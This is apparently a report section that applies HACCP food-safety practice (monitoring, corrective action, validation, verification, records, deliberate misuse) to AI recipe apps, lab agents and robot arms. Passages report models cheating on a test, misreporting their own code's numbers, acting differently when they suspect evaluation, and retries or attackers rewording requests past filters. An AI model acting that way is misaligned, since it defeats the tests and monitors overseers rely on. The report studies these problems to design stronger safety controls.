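The time between measurements determines how much food a failure puts in doubt. Suppose the patty line makes 2,000 patties an hour and the operator probes them every 30 minutes. If one reading is good and the next is bad, the fault could have started just after the good one, so up to 1,000 patties are suspect. Probing every six minutes would reduce that to 200.

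The right frequency also depends on how quickly a fault develops. A sieve breaks suddenly, while a cold store may warm up over several hours. Suppose the laboratory's heating block normally sits at 45 °C, the limit for acetone is 51 °C, and a stuck thermostat can heat the block by 5 °C a minute. The block would reach the limit in 72 seconds, so the monitor has to detect the fault and cut the power within that time. A sensor that reads every ten seconds can do this, unlike a chemist who checks every 15 minutes.

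Robots need much faster monitoring. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 16 cm between readings if a sensor takes ten readings a second, and 1.6 metres if it takes one.

AI operators have an advantage over most food businesses in monitoring, because software can check every recipe and every machine command. But it can check only the data it receives, and the recipe app never receives a temperature reading from the chicken a user cooks.

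Codex also advises businesses to act on trends before they miss a limit. If patty temperatures fall from 78 °C to 75 °C over an afternoon, the operator should slow the belt without waiting for them to reach 73 °C. Similarly, a laboratory could investigate if its software starts refusing more of the agent's commands after an update.

### After a missed limit

Under Codex guidance, each critical control point needs written corrective actions. Staff bring the step back under control, set aside the affected food, decide what to do with it, and look for the cause. The person who evaluates the readings needs the authority to act on them, because holding a batch costs money.

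The factory may be able to reheat the food or divert it to another use instead of destroying it, but neither works for every hazard. *Staphylococcus* bacteria, for example, can leave a toxin that survives cooking, and Codex gives this as a case where the food may have to be destroyed.

Finding the cause can change how much food is suspect. If the belt sped up at 2.10 pm, the patties cooked before then are probably safe. If the probe has been reading three degrees too high since Monday, everything cooked since then is suspect.

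For an AI system, the closest thing to recooking a patty is asking the model to try again. This is riskier because recooking kills the bacteria, while a second attempt at a recipe may only change the wording enough to get past the filter. If the model keeps producing unsafe versions and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance could be higher if someone deliberately searches for wording that the filter misses.

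The written corrective action should therefore be to cap the number of attempts, then refuse the request or send it to a person. Retries are less of a problem when the check measures the hazard directly. For example, a rule that rejects any heater setting above 51 °C works as well on the tenth attempt as on the first.

### Turning laboratory rules into automatic checks

Laboratories already have plenty of written safety rules, but a robot's controller can't use them as they stand. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, built a system that converts them into checks. They collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and expanded these to 812 examples by paraphrasing. They then trained a language model to turn each rule into a form with six entries. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient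 in bleach), the form looks roughly like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Incompatible chemicals |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pouring, transferring, mixing |
| Condition | The receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

Ordinary software selects a matching check from a fixed library and fills in the details. It rejects any form it can't turn into a check. This happens in advance, so no language model runs inside the control loop.

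While the robot works, the software tracks each container's contents, volume, temperature and capacity, and the arm's position and motion. It compares each proposed action with this record and allows, changes or blocks it. It could therefore detect that a command to move 5 mL from one position to another would mix bleach and acid, even if the command didn't identify either substance. Its chemical checks are basic, because it looks up pairs of substances in a table and doesn't simulate reactions.

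Yang and colleagues first replayed 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 were unsafe and 30 were safe.

| How the rules were translated | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 34 | 9 |
| Trained language model | 41 | 7 |
| Correct forms, written by people | 54 | 4 |

The trained model caught 59% of the unsafe scenarios. Of those it missed, better translation could have caught 13, but the other 16 needed kinds of checks that the library didn't contain, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. In HACCP terms, those 16 were hazards missing from the plan, which monitoring can't make up for.

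The live trials took place in a laboratory simulator called LabUtopia, so they don't show how the system would perform on a physical robot. The checks intervened in at most 0.5% of control steps, and the robot completed its tasks at least as often as before. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 46.7% for heating a liquid but barely changed for picking up objects, from 94.3% to 95.0%. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

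In tests on unfamiliar sources of rules, unsafe events occurred in an average of 23.8% of episodes with the best version of LabGuard, compared with 39.5% when an untrained language model translated the rules. False interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%, and task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2%. But the safety software itself logged the unsafe events, so the count would omit any hazard it didn't recognise. Even the recorded rate of unsafe events would be unacceptable for a cooking step in a food factory.

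In a separate pouring test with a deliberately weak controller, the full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. Simple limits on the arm's position and speed alone cut them to 0.9, so a laboratory with little time to build a monitor should probably start with those limits.

### Watching a robot as it works

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a comparable system for robots that did better in its main test. SafeGate uses a language model to list the hazards in a command, then fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or ask a person for more information. If SafeGate authorises the command, it writes conditions for the task. Some must hold throughout, some before a particular action, and some make the robot stop.

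SafeGate blocked all 100 unsafe commands in the benchmark and 6 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, allowed 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. These figures cover only the screening of commands before the robot moves. Obi and colleagues tried the monitoring on a physical robot but report only qualitative results.

Monitors that predict whether a robot's task is about to fail have better evidence from physical tests. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm, was about 80%. Its check of the current camera image took under 10 milliseconds, during which a walking person moves less than 2 cm. The team recorded the alarms without letting them stop the robot, so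 the experiment doesn't show whether stopping would have helped.

Another monitor, tested in simulation, compares which objects a robot's model is attending to with the pattern from a successful run. In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that it would have stopped 87 to 100% of failing episodes and 3 to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second episode, partly because the monitor waits until a deviation has lasted three seconds. That wait is reasonable if the arm is reaching for the wrong bowl, but a person can walk almost five metres in three seconds, so the arm with the hot pan would still need a distance sensor and an interlock.

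Both monitors also check for failed tasks, which aren't the same as hazards. For example, a robot can carry the pan to the right place but burn someone on the way.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which one in 1,000 is unsafe. A filter catches 95% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

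| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter lets 50 unsafe outputs through. It flags 10,940 outputs, of which only 950, or about 9%, are unsafe. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged outputs would take a person 365 hours. The reviewer would release more than nine out of ten of them, which makes it easy to start approving everything.

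Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% reduces the number of unsafe outputs that get through from 50 to 10, but still only 9% of alarms are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% makes almost half the alarms correct, but 50 unsafe outputs still get through.

A test with many unsafe cases can hide this problem. In the LabGuard replay, 41 of the trained model's 48 alarms (85%) were correct because 70% of the scenarios were unsafe. If the same error rates applied where one action in 1,000 was unsafe, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. Routine work may well cause fewer false alarms than the replay's 30 safe scenarios did, but an operator should measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding who will handle the alarms.

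How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one costs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stops the task and the robot starts again. In simplified form, acting on alarms is worthwhile if

f < [p/(1 − p)] × (d × S/F).

Here *f* is the share of good runs that the monitor stops, *p* is the share of runs that would fail, and *d* is the share of those failures that the monitor catches. *S* is the saving from stopping a failing run early, and *F* is the loss from a false alarm, including the repeated attempt.

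In one setup, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. Stopping a failure saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even if it stopped about 1% of good runs, but it stopped 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at only 2.0 to 3.3% of good runs across the two main setups.

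This calculation counts time and resets but not injuries. If each correct stop also prevented enough damage to be worth one full reset, the same method would give a break-even rate of about 10%, and the monitor would be worth using. Preventing a serious burn is worth far more than a reset, so a kitchen should tolerate many unnecessary stops from the arm that carries the pan, provided that stopping does prevent the burn.

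### Two filters with the same blind spot

Adding a second filter is an obvious way to catch more unsafe outputs. If each filter misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply 10% by 10% and conclude that only 1% will get past both. This is correct only if the misses are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe outputs and the first filter misses 100. If the second filter misses 10% of those, ten get through. If it misses half, 50 get through. If it misses everything the first filter misses, all 100 get through.

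Filters trained on similar data are likely to miss the same hazards. Two filters trained on bestselling cookbooks, which rarely give a temperature, could both accept "cook until no longer pink", and the operator might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation that the instruction is safe.

*SAGE* (2026) shows that adding filters can't guarantee a joint miss rate below the probability of a shared failure. For example, suppose 3% of unsafe outputs get past every filter for the same reason, and each filter's other misses are independent. With two filters that each miss 10% overall, about 3.5% of unsafe outputs get through. A third filter reduces this to just over 3%, and more filters with the same weakness can't bring it below 3%.

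*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a comparison of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

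A second model may miss the same errors as the first, even if it comes from another company. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that models acting as judges prefer their own outputs. When checks miss the same cases, it can be hard to tell whether the checks share a weakness or the cases are harder for every check. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tried to separate these two explanations for checks on agents' actions but couldn't.

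An operator can measure how often two filters fail together without knowing why, by running both on the same set of unsafe outputs and counting how many get past both. The second check should also work differently from the first. For the recipe app, ordinary software can look for the thermometer instruction, and for the laboratory, a temperature probe can measure the block. Even these checks can fail together with another if both rely on the same wrong information, such as an incorrect label on a bottle.

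### What an operator can still hold

A patty factory can hold a batch because time passes between cooking and shipping it. An AI system often has no such gap between producing an output and releasing it, unless its designers create one.

Many chatbots display text as they write it, so a cook may read half a recipe before the app can check all of it. The app can instead check the finished recipe before displaying it, which makes the cook wait a few seconds. If the operator finds an error after the cook has read the recipe, it can correct the saved copy and send a warning, but this helps only if the cook hasn't served the food yet.

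In the laboratory, the software can hold a command until it has passed every check, but nobody can undo the pouring of a reagent. Containing the affected samples is easier. If the agent used the wrong unit for a stock solution, the laboratory can isolate every vial that contains liquid from that stock, provided it has recorded which vials those are.

A stop command may not take effect at once. In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent controlled a real robot arm that divided water between two dishes. The target was 3 or 4 g in each dish, within half a gram. The control software checked every movement and never blocked a stop command, but in the third run about 0.8 g of water reached the dish after the stop command. The agent saved a rule to stop about 0.8 g before the target, and it met the target in both dishes in the next two runs.

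The extra 0.8 g only made the pour less accurate with water, but it could be hazardous with a reagent that reacts violently above a certain amount. The robot therefore has to stop pouring early enough to allow for the liquid still on its way, and somebody has to measure how much that is for each liquid and container.

### A model version as a food lot

In food production, a lot is a quantity of food made under essentially the same conditions, so one undercooked patty gives the factory reason to suspect the rest of its lot. The closest equivalent for an AI system is all the output of one version. This comparison is this report's own analysis, and it only partly holds.

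A fault in a model version can spread much more widely than a fault in a food lot, because every user shares the same model. Suppose a new version of the recipe app gives unsafe advice about leftover rice. The app writes 10,000 recipes a day, and 2% of them involve leftover rice. If nobody notices the fault for three days, the app will have produced 600 unsafe recipes.

On the other hand, an operator that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw a version from all its users within minutes, while a food company has to find boxes in shops and home freezers. The operator can also search its logs for the 600 recipes, whereas a factory can't examine patties that people have already taken home. But withdrawal doesn't undo what users have already cooked, and an operator has little control over a model once people have downloaded its weights.

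To identify the lot, the log should record the versions of the app's instructions, filter and ingredient database as well as the model's, because a change to any of them can make a recipe unsafe. The laboratory should also log the heater's firmware version and the calibration date of its sensor.

Going back to the previous version is a common remedy, but the operator has to keep that version available and know that it doesn't have a worse fault, since the new version may have been introduced to fix one.

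Factories can produce food in smaller lots to limit how much they might have to throw away. The app's operator can similarly give a new version to 1% of customers first. In the rice example, about six people would then receive the bad advice in three days. But a rare fault is also less likely to show up among so few customers.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping, the usual response to danger, isn't always safe, as the example of the arm holding a hot pan shows. Switching off a heater is normally a good idea, but switching off the cooling or stirring during a reaction that produces heat could make the reaction run out of control.

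The alarm also has to come early enough to prevent harm. In one task from the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, models must identify the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented an injury. Jindal and colleagues found that the smaller, faster models that can run on a robot generally scored lower on the benchmark than larger ones. Robot designers may therefore have to choose between speed and accuracy.

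Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how quickly the chance to recover disappears. They saved the state of a simulated robot at many points in each run, then restarted it from each point to see what could still succeed. In one setup with 66 failures, only 14 had any point from which carrying on was likely to work. This rose to 34 when the robot could also follow a short recovery script: pause, lower and release any object it was holding, and pull back. For the runs that the script could save, the last point from which recovery was likely typically came around step 64 of 220, while one monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average.

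The recovery script didn't always help. With a deliberately weakened version of the robot's controller, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. A kitchen can't assume that a recovery that is safe for one robot will be safe for another.

SafeGate takes a strict approach. Once it has halted the robot, it rejects every further action, so the planning model can't talk its way past the stop. For the arm with the hot pan, a better rule would allow one prearranged movement, depending on where the pan is:

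- If the pan is still on the hob, the arm lets go and the hob switches off.
- If the pan is just above the hob, the arm lowers it again.
- If the pan is halfway across and a person is close, the arm slows to a stop and sounds an alarm. It keeps its grip until the person has moved away, then puts the pan on a heatproof shelf.

The gripper also has to stay closed if the power fails. Someone should test all these movements with a pan of cold water before the arm carries hot oil.

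### A written plan for each case

The corrective actions for the three running cases could look like this. The entries are invented, and a real plan would name the people responsible.

| | Recipe app | Laboratory agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The app has sent out a poultry recipe without the thermometer instruction | The block is above 51 °C while it holds sealed vials of acetone | A person is closer to the hot pan than the minimum distance |
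| Restore control | Stop offering poultry recipes from this version | Cut the heater's power, keep the safety shield closed and let the vials cool | Make the prearranged movement for the pan's position |
| Hold | Search the log for other recipes with the same fault and block the saved copies | Pause the agent's queue and isolate the vials | Keep the arm out of use |
| Decide what to do | Correct the recipes and warn everyone who opened one | A chemist decides whether to discard the samples | Check the person for burns, then the pan and gripper for damage |
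| Find the cause | Compare the versions of the model, instructions and release check | Compare the command, the sensor readings and the bottle's label | Compare the planned path with the sensor record |
| Restart | After the release check has caught a set of deliberately faulty recipes | After a test run with an empty block | After a test with a cold pan and a dummy in the path |

The warning to the app's customers should say what was wrong and what to do now. "Your saved recipe left out a step: check that the chicken reaches 74 °C" is useful to someone who hasn't cooked yet. Someone who has already eaten needs to know which symptoms to watch for.

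The AI system shouldn't be able to lift its own hold, since operators can pressure a model into unsafe actions, as in Alt's robot tests. If only a named chemist can reopen the locked queue, the hold doesn't depend on the model resisting that pressure. The chemist might still give in, so the plan should specify which test result must be recorded before the queue reopens.

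## Validation and verification: showing that the controls work

In HACCP, validation is evidence, obtained before use, that a control can achieve its intended safety result. Without it, a factory could keep every patty above the critical limit and still make people ill because the limit is too low. Verification consists of checks during operation that staff are following the plan and that it is working. These checks guard against problems such as a temperature probe that reads three degrees too high.

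For the patty line, a laboratory study of how many *Salmonella* cells survive at 74 °C is validation. Checking every morning that the probe reads 0 °C in ice water is verification. The factory needs both because *Salmonella* can survive if the limit is too low or the probe is faulty, and each test detects only one of these problems.

Engineers use "validation" and "verification" differently from HACCP practitioners. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, which draws on long experience with critical systems such as flight control, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use "requirements validation" to mean checking whether the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and "verification" to mean checking whether the finished system meets those requirements. Much of this work happens before an aircraft enters service, so most of it would count as validation in HACCP.

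Under Codex Alimentarius, a business needs evidence for its whole plan, including how often staff take measurements and what they do after a deviation, before it starts using the plan. The evidence can come from published research, mathematical models, new experiments or official guidance. Once the line is running, the business must also show that it can maintain control under production conditions, since an oven that heats a few test patties evenly may not do so with a full belt. Any change that could affect safety calls for a review and, if necessary, a new validation.

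### How much a clean test record proves

An AI operator could try to validate a recipe app by testing a large number of its recipes. Suppose the team tests n recipes and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful recipes is p and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

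The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the 88,300 recipes from PAK'nSAVE's Savey Meal-bot would have included about 265 harmful ones.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 tests with no harmful recipes. At two minutes per recipe, an expert would need 10,000 hours to judge them, or about five years of full-time work. If one recipe is harmful, the number of tests needed rises to about 474,000.

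An app can meet the required rate and still fail this test. If its true rate is one harmful recipe in 300,000, three times better than required, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful recipe in 300,000. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million to have a 90% chance of producing none.

Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failure rate below one in a billion per hour as an example target for a critical system. By the same formula, a team would need three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers therefore rely mainly on a detailed understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing one from the outside gives "very low confidence".

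The formula also requires independent tests, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model's outputs aren't always independent. If the team ran one chicken request 300,000 times, it would learn a lot about that request but nothing about requests involving leftover rice. If it ran 1,000 different requests 300 times each, and each request either always failed or never did, it would have only 1,000 independent tests and a bound of 0.3%.

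Many requests fail only some of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with two small models and 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Share of unsafe answers, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
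| Share of unsafe answers, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed at least half of the prompts that could fail. A HACCP team needs to know which requests are dangerous, so the overall rate isn't enough. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes a similar point about tests with three runs per prompt, where a clean result shows only that no failure appeared in those runs.

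Making a model less random doesn't eliminate failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of runs at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

### Why heat treatment needs fewer tests

A laboratory can use a small piece of meat to show that cooking achieves a six-log reduction, which leaves one bacterium in a million alive. It can inject the meat with, say, 100 million *Listeria* cells, hold it at 70 °C and count the survivors at intervals. With the D-value of 20 seconds from the section on critical limits, about a million cells would remain after 40 seconds, 10,000 after 80 seconds and 100 after two minutes.

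Each bacterial cell is a trial, so one piece of meat provides 100 million trials. The trials aren't fully independent, because cells in a cold spot tend to survive together, but the laboratory can account for that by measuring at the slowest-heating point. The counts also follow a regular curve, so food scientists can calculate the effect of a slightly longer or hotter treatment.

The recipe app has no equivalent of this curve. A team can make a model fail more often, for example by giving it confusing requests, but doesn't know how that failure rate relates to the rate in ordinary use.

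### Tests that don't resemble real use

The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Prompts that a developer writes for the test will probably be clearer than those customers type while distracted. Some important requests may also be rare. If 2% of recipes involve leftover rice, a test of 1,000 typical recipes includes only about 20 of them. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for the app as a whole but about 14% for leftover rice.

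The best approach is to draw the test from real requests and then add many more from the most hazardous groups. A new app has no real requests yet, so its operator can start with a few customers and have a person review every recipe. These reviews would provide evidence similar to what Codex asks for in the early period of production. The operator should repeat the sampling later, because the app's users could change overnight, for example after a mention on a student website.

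The operator can also measure how much test results differ from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real work, using long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. These tests were too pessimistic, but an operator's own tests could instead overstate how safe a system is.

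### When the model changes

A new model version requires new evidence that the controls work, much as a switch to fattier meat does in a factory. The model update is a bigger change, though, because nobody can list everything that differs between the versions.

One informal experiment shows how much a model update can matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The newer version cheated less often here, but the rate measured on the old version would still have been wrong for the new one.

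If the app's operator needs 300,000 clean tests for each version and its supplier releases a new version every month, the operator would have to run 3.6 million tests a year. It can reduce the work by staying on one version for as long as the supplier offers it. Before validating a new version, it can rerun every request that has ever caused a failure, so that it can reject a bad version quickly. A version that passes still needs the full set of tests.

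The operator can also limit revalidation to what the change affects. The examples below are invented.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Tests of the complete application on recent requests, and a search for new kinds of error |
| New solvent on the laboratory's list | Tests of the temperature check for that solvent |
| New heating block | Measurements of the hottest vial and of how quickly the power cuts out |
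| Students start to use the laboratory agent | The hazard analysis, because students are less likely to notice an error |
| New colours in the recipe app | Nothing, if the safety instruction is still easy to read |

An operator can revalidate only after changes it knows about. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the operator's evidence may go out of date unnoticed. The contract should therefore require the supplier to notify the operator of every update.

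### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects a test, unlike bacteria, which die at 74 °C whether or not anyone is studying them. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

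If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, running more tests doesn't help, because even 300,000 clean results would show only how it behaves under that suspicion. In the Fable experiment, peralice added a line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, so a tester who used that line would have underestimated the model's usual rate by a factor of almost five. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

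Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour, though. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. It shifted substantially when they stated the test's purpose, and a false purpose moved it in the opposite direction from the true one. The purpose a model attributes to a test may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle how common the problem is.

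The operator can make its tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests with the same tools and instructions that customers' requests receive. It can also compare the rate of refused commands in tests with the rate in ordinary work, and a large difference would be a reason to distrust the tests. Neither method can prove that the model never detected a test, so a control that doesn't depend on whether it does is better protection, such as a heater cut-out that trips at the same temperature in tests and in real use.

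### Validating the check instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using a simple, thoroughly tested "guard" when a result is hard to produce but easy to check. The guard monitors the complicated component and blocks anything outside safe bounds. The laboratory's pre-execution check is a good example because it can compare a heater setting with a maximum in one line of code, even though a good chemical procedure is difficult to write.

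The laboratory may be able to test such a check completely. If it has ten solvents and the heater accepts settings from 20 to 150 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, there are 13,010 combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The team needs no statistical bound because the test covers every combination. The team should also test malformed commands, such as a blank solvent or a temperature in Fahrenheit, and repeat some of the tests on the real heater in case a relay sticks.

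When the team can't test every case, it can still plant faults, much as a food laboratory injects bacteria. The chance of an unsafe command reaching the heater is

P(model produces an unsafe command) × P(check misses it, given that it is unsafe).

Suppose 3,000 ordinary runs produce no unsafe commands and the check catches all of 3,000 planted ones. Each probability then has an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, so their product is at most one in a million. Direct testing of the whole system would take three million runs to show the same thing. (Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the product is at least 90%, not 95%.)

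This works only if the planted faults resemble those the model produces. Suppose a tenth of the model's unsafe commands involve a mislabelled bottle, which the check always misses, and the team planted no faults of that kind. The bound on the whole system would then be 1 in 10,000, a hundred times worse than the team believed. A new model version can cause the same problem by making new kinds of error, so after an update the team can rely on its earlier evidence about the check only if it also looks for such errors.

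A check can also work perfectly and enforce the wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to mistakes in validating the safety requirements, and none to software that failed to meet them. Their example is the fatal crashes involving MCAS, a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX whose safety analysis hadn't dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. In the laboratory, the check could enforce acetone's temperature limit without error while a reaction in the sealed vial gives off gas and bursts the vial at 40 °C. Even complete testing of the check wouldn't reveal this hazard, because the plan never included it.

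How much a separate check helps also depends on what it has to detect. For the robot arm, a light curtain stops the motors when anything breaks a beam, so an engineer can test it on its own. A camera system that distinguishes children from adults is itself a learned model, so it has the same statistical problem as the model it is meant to check.

Exhaustive software testing helps the recipe app least. Its developer can test whether the software adds the thermometer instruction to every recipe on a list of poultry dishes, but the control is meant to ensure that chicken is properly cooked, and some cooks ignore the instruction. Validating the control therefore requires studies of cooks.

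### Verification by someone else

Under Codex, the verifier can't be the person who monitors or the person who takes corrective action, so a small business may need an outside expert.

One reason for the rule is that people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Suppose a chemist enters acetone's boiling point in a table as 65 °C instead of 56 °C and then tests the check against the same table. Every test will pass, but a colleague who looks up the boiling point in a handbook would find the error.

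In critical systems, engineers may require verification to be both technically and organisationally independent. Asking the model to review its own commands provides neither kind of independence. For technical independence, a laboratory could have the verifier use a separate thermometer and separate reference data. For organisational independence, the verifier could report to someone other than the agent's project manager.

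The verifier's routine for the laboratory agent could include the following:

- Each morning, send a command to heat sealed acetone to 60 °C, with the heater disconnected, and confirm that the check refuses it.
- Each week, compare the limits in the software with the approved list. This would have caught the limit that went straight into the database in the Toronto trial.
- Each month, compare the block's sensor with a calibrated thermometer.
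- After every deviation, confirm that staff held the right samples and found the cause.

As with monitoring, the gap between tests determines how many commands the laboratory has to review after a failure.

### Records for an investigation

Verification depends on records, and so does any investigation after someone gets hurt. For example, a person can't tell by looking at an irradiated spice how much radiation it received. A Codex code in FAO's *Food Hygiene (Basic Texts)* requires an irradiation plant's records to link information from several sources to the treated food. Shipping documents identify the plant, date, dose and lot.

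An AI system needs records that connect in the same way. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) treats investigation after an incident as a separate part of AI oversight, alongside audits before deployment and monitoring during operation. The following list for the three running cases is original analysis.

| Record | Recipe app | Laboratory agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model, instructions and ingredient database | Model, control software and solvent list | Planning model and motion controller |
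| Input | Ingredients and allergies the customer entered | The chemist's request and the barcodes on the bottles | The request and the camera images |
| Output | The recipe as the customer saw it | The procedure and the exact machine commands | The planned path |
| Check results | Whether the thermometer instruction was present | The setting, the limit and the decision | Results of the speed and zone checks |
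| Sensor log | None | Block temperature | Arm position and distance to the nearest person |
| Human decision | Any correction or warning by staff | Who approved a limit or overrode a refusal | Who restarted the arm after a stop |

Suppose a vial of acetone bursts overnight because its contents came from a bottle mislabelled as toluene. The command log shows only that the agent set the heater to 90 °C, which makes the model look responsible. The input record shows that the bottle's barcode identified the contents as toluene, for which 90 °C was within the limit, and the record of human decisions shows who put the label on. Without those two records, the laboratory might replace the model and leave a shelf of mislabelled bottles in use.

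The operator has to save the output itself, because running the same input again may produce something different. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing the random seed, a number that determines a model's random choices, can change whether the model refuses a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. An investigator who reruns a harmful request and gets a safe answer has therefore not shown that the original answer was safe.

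An agent's account of its own actions isn't enough either. In the Fable tests, peralice found cases where the model misreported the numbers in its own code. The log should contain the command the heater received and the temperature that followed. All the devices also need to use the same clock. If the arm's clock runs half a second behind the distance sensor's, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the arm started moving before the person stepped in.

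Codex allows some small food businesses to record only the readings that miss a limit. For an AI system, this practice would leave out many harmful outputs, because they often pass every check. Saving every output takes little storage if the outputs are text. At 5 kilobytes each, 10,000 recipes a day would take up about 18 gigabytes a year. The records may include allergies and other health information, so the operator should restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period.

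Storing more data wouldn't make up for the recipe app's missing sensor log. If a customer gets *Salmonella* from a chicken thigh, an investigator could confirm from the records that the recipe specified 74 °C, but would have to ask the customer whether the chicken reached that temperature.

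## Deliberate misuse and unsafe interactions

A HACCP team looks mainly for accidents, one process step at a time, so its plan can miss deliberate harm. It can also miss harm that arises when people and machines each do their jobs correctly but the combination is dangerous. Food companies have added separate methods to deal with attackers and fraudsters. Safety engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe combinations.

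### Likelihood is a poor guide to an attacker

The failure rate for ordinary requests is almost useless for predicting whether someone can deliberately get dangerous instructions from a recipe app. If one in ten million ordinary requests produces such instructions, an app that writes 10,000 recipes a day would produce them about once in three years, and a HACCP team might decide that the hazard isn't reasonably likely. But a person who wants dangerous instructions can search for a request that produces them and then use it every day. Running 300,000 ordinary requests without a failure wouldn't be a much better way to predict that person's chance of success.

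BSI, Britain's national standards body, distinguishes hazards from threats in its *Guide to protecting and defending food and drink from deliberate attack* (2017). Hazards arise by accident or from ignorance or incompetence, while threats arise from ill intent. BSI considers HACCP effective against accidental contamination but notes that companies haven't routinely used it against deliberate attacks.

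An attacker can also defeat a measurement that works well against accidents. In 2008, fraudsters added the industrial chemical melamine to milk to raise its result on a protein test that measured nitrogen. According to BSI, more than 50,000 babies went to hospital and six died, although the fraudsters wanted money and didn't intend to make anyone ill. In unadulterated milk, more nitrogen means more protein. A measurement is useful as a critical limit because of a stable relation like this one, but the relation stops holding when someone profits from breaking it.

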